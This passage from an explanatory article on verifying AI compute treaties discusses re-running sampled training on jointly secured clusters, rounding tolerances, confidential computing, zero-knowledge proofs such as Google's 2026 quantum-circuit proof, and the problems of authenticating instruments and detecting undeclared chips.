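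Once the inspectors have matched a model to its hash, the closed cluster can also run agreed safety tests on it and release only the score. This would suit an agreement that limits what models can do rather than how much computation went into them.

### When honest runs differ

Two runs of the same program may give slightly different results even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next.

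A difference in the last digit of one weight completely changes a file's hash. The operator can prevent such differences by fixing the order of every addition, but this may slow the chips down, and the closed cluster would probably need the same type of chip. Alternatively, the cluster could compare the weights themselves and accept small differences. These differences grow as training continues, so the intervals would have to be short. The two sides would also have to agree on a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding but too narrow to hide a different computation.

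Text generation needs a different comparison. If a model assigns almost equal probability to two words, a rounding difference can change which one it outputs, and everything after that word may change too. The cluster should therefore read the recorded answer one word at a time, rather than write its own, and check that the declared model could plausibly have produced each word. An answer from a larger, undeclared model would contain too many words to which the declared model assigns low probability.

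### Who would build the cluster

Neither side would accept a cluster that the other had built alone. The host would worry about a hidden transmitter, and the inspectors that the cluster would report a match every time, regardless of the truth. Baker and colleagues list building small, jointly secured clusters among the practical tasks that remain. Both sides would guard the cluster, which would probably stay in the host's country because a company is unlikely to let its weights go abroad.

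Choosing the chips would be harder, because Chinese officials might not trust an American chip to check an American company, and American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. The two governments could put an American cluster and a Chinese cluster in the same sealed room and require both to report a match. This would follow Cankaya's suggestion that each side use its own processors to check the other's work. But different types of chip round numbers differently, so the tolerance would have to be wider, which would give an operator more room to cheat.

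### Confidential computing and cryptographic proofs

With confidential computing, the chip that did the original work also provides the evidence. The chip keeps data encrypted whenever it is outside a protected area, and hashes the program it loads. It then signs the hash with a private key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. An inspector can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program without seeing the data.

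This slows computing only slightly. Researchers at ETH Zurich found in 2025 that H100s in confidential mode generated text 4 to 8 per cent more slowly than usual. However, attestation identifies the program but not necessarily what it did, since an approved training program can train a forbidden model if the operator gives it different data and settings. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer and trust that the key is still secret. Physical attacks on several makers' chips have weakened trust in attestation, and a data centre's owner has plenty of unsupervised time with the hardware to attempt one.

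A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The operator's software turns every step of the computation into an equation and combines the equations so that one false step would make nearly all the values an inspector might check wrong. The inspector can then confirm a very long computation by checking a few values chosen at random, and the operator can mask those values to hide the data. But producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself.

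The technique has improved quickly. In 2015 Marleau and colleagues wrote that proving knowledge of a message with a given hash could take hours or days. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo took less than 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion weights had processed a passage of text correctly. A chip can process the text without a proof in under a second, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long.

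At that rate, proving a 100-day training run on the same chips would take about 274 years. Even proving the sample of 300 intervals would take 300 days. Inspectors could use cryptographic proofs for small, important steps, such as showing that a declared model gave a particular answer, but they would have to check the training by re-running samples of it.

| | Re-running samples | Confidential computing | Cryptographic proof |
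|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors have to trust** | The closed cluster | The chip's maker and its secret key | The mathematics and the proof software |
| **Extra computation** | 0.3% in the example above | 4–8% when generating text | Roughly 1,000 times the original work |
| **What it can cover** | Samples of a large training run | All the work on chips with this feature | Single answers from modest models |

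### Google's proof about code-breaking

In March 2026 Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support an estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption. Google wanted to warn people who rely on this encryption without publishing instructions for breaking it. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for the attack. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

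The proof covers the most computationally demanding part of the attack, point addition, which the quantum computer repeats 28 times. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* states the exact claim for the smaller circuit: Google has a point-addition circuit that uses at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates, and gives the right answer on all 9,024 test inputs. Each repetition needs 16 more qubits and about 197,000 more gates to look up values in a table. The whole attack therefore takes 1,191 logical qubits and 28 × 2.897 million, or about 81 million, gates.

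An ordinary computer can run these tests, because point addition uses ordinary logic and gives a definite answer for each input. Google's researchers published a hash of the secret circuit and used the circuit to generate the test inputs. They could not pick easy inputs, because any change to the circuit would have changed all 9,024 inputs. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10³⁹. The attack would still nearly always work with an error rate below 1 per cent.

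They then produced a short proof that a public testing program had run correctly on the secret circuit. The program took billions of processor steps, which the software divided into blocks of about 4 million. A training run of 10²⁴ operations is on the order of a hundred trillion times as long.

The proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) also reports that the researcher Keegan Ryan found bugs in the public code that could have let invalid circuits pass. Google has fixed them, but a treaty agency that relied on such proofs would need the software examined as carefully as any other instrument.

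The secret also lasted only about two months after the announcement. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits with similar costs and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. He had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, a member of that team, now thinks it should have published openly, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and lets them know that it can be solved. Criminals or spies can also learn from the proof whom to threaten for the details. Gidney's view contradicts that of Babbush and Neven, who had urged other teams to follow Google's example.

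The proof was useful to treaty negotiators because it put an upper limit on the number of logical qubits an attack needs. A cap of 1,500 logical qubits would clearly be too high. But the proof did not show that a cap of 1,100 would be safe, because somebody might find a circuit that needs fewer.

A proof of this kind also cannot show that no code-breaking quantum computer exists. A circuit's owner needs only one example to prove that the circuit exists, but proving that no such machine exists would mean ruling out every laboratory where one might be. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* warns that the first sign of an early machine may be stolen cryptocurrency, not an announcement.

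### Trusting the instrument

Before an inspection, the host has to make sure that the instrument does not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to make sure that it gives true results. Arms-control specialists call the first task certification and the second authentication. The two conflict because each side wants time alone with the instrument but fears what the other might do to it when alone. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) points out that certification gives the host an ideal opportunity to tamper. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), the initiative never worked out how one party could authenticate an instrument without making the others trust it less.

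One solution is to make the instrument simple enough for both sides to check every part. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each about a centimetre across. Inspectors can X-ray these or cut them open. A digital chip may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, which are far too small to show up in X-ray images.

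The instrument sends pulses of neutrons through the object. Slower neutrons reach the detector later, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular speeds, so the arrival times reveal which isotopes are present. Its circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in two agreed time windows and blocks the other signals before anyone can record them. Only 15 components handle the raw signal. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam also disguises the two counts.

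The instrument distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a real warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a bad component during manufacture or shipping. They have not yet worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

Inspectors of AI data centres can't copy this approach, because one Blackwell chip has about 208 billion transistors. They could instead copy a precaution from Philippe and colleagues' procedure, in which the inspector chooses some of the host's detectors for the inspection and can take the others home to test. Suppose the host supplied 400 new chips for a closed cluster, and the inspectors chose 110 at random to take apart before any secret data reached the chips. If the host had altered ten of the 400, the inspectors would have a 96 per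 cent chance of taking at least one of them. If the host needed to alter only one chip, that chance would fall to 28 per cent. The inspectors would also have to recognise the alteration, which might be invisible even under an electron microscope.

### Equipment that nobody declares

Even a perfect instrument can test only what the host presents for inspection. A state could prove that all 100,000 of its declared chips had done permitted work while another 29,000, at an undeclared site, completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The state would have broken the treaty even though its proof was correct. Zero-knowledge methods can reduce what a state loses by declaring a site, since inspectors would learn less there, but a state that wants to cheat would still have reason not to declare it.

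The Trilateral Initiative's designers dealt with part of this problem. Besides using the pass-or-fail instrument, inspectors would have monitored the perimeter of the plant that converted the plutonium into a less sensitive form. Once a year they would have gone inside under managed access to check for stockpiled weapon parts and undeclared openings in the perimeter. But the United States and Russia would each have decided which plutonium to submit, and the inspectors would have had no way to check the rest.
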